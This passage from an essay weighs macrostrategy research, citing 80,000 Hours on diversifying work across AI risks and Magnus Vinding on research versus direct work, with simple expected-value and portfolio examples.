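80,000 Hours makes the more practical case that people should spread their effort over many possible dangers from AI, since nobody knows which will turn out to be real, and that some people should look further ahead. It says macrostrategy has already helped widen the field beyond AI systems with the wrong goals. Other people now work on AI-assisted pandemics, for instance, and on measuring how far AI is taking power away from people. It also credits macrostrategists with pioneering the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, a question the AI company Anthropic now has on its agenda.

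These examples of influence count against the complaint that nobody outside the field has any use for its ideas. But influence does not make the ideas right, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges when it brings up Ehrlich. Researchers can study several of the dangers without accepting the argument that first drew attention to them.

Splitting a budget between projects makes a bad result less likely, but it doesn't by itself improve the average. If the money is divided evenly between two independent projects like the government's, each with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 of harm, the expected value is still 2, but the chance of doing harm overall falls from 40% to 16%. If both projects depend on the same assumption, such as the technological completion conjecture, they may succeed or fail together, and then splitting the money doesn't make harm less likely. A varied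 portfolio therefore needs projects with different assumptions as well as different topics.

The argument also leaves open how large macrostrategy's share should be. The field has only dozens of people, so a few more could be worth paying for even if most of them found nothing, but that would not justify moving thousands of people out of medicine.

### Research and direct work

A portfolio can also include direct work with visible results. The philosopher Magnus Vinding discusses the choice between research and direct work in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*. He grants that direct work often has clearer feedback, that it teaches things people can't learn from theory alone, and that some problems, such as factory farming, are obviously bad without further study.

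Feedback matters because it lets people combine many weak signals. In the example, one judgement that is right 60% of the time was worthless to the government. The majority of three independent judgements of that quality is right about 65% of the time, which is worth roughly half a unit, and adding more judgements would increase that value. A vaccination team gets new evidence every month and can change its methods when children keep falling ill. Macrostrategists can consult their colleagues, but judgements within one small field are less independent.

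Vinding nevertheless concludes that altruists do too little research. He thinks people are biased towards action because it feels satisfying and makes them look caring. He also worries about undiscovered crucial considerations. He recommends spending at least a year on fundamental values, another on choosing a cause and a third on finding the best ways to help. Three years is less than a tenth of a 40-year career. He also recommends that society focus on research for at least a few years before spending most of its resources on direct action for the long-term future.

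His case for reading before choosing a career is convincing, since a beginner can learn a lot from what others already know. It is less clear that more original research on the distant future would help, because the considerations he worries about can mislead researchers too. Feedback also doesn't settle the question for someone who cares mainly about that future. A donor can use monthly malaria figures to check whether nets are saving children, but not to predict what those children's great-grandchildren will do. If he wants to improve the next million years, he has to rely on speculation whichever project he funds.

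80,000 Hours suggests that future macrostrategists first try AI governance or technical safety research, where the questions are more concrete and the feedback is better. Employers could then see how often an applicant had been right about those questions. They would still have to guess how much of the applicant's skill carries over to questions that nobody will be able to answer for centuries.
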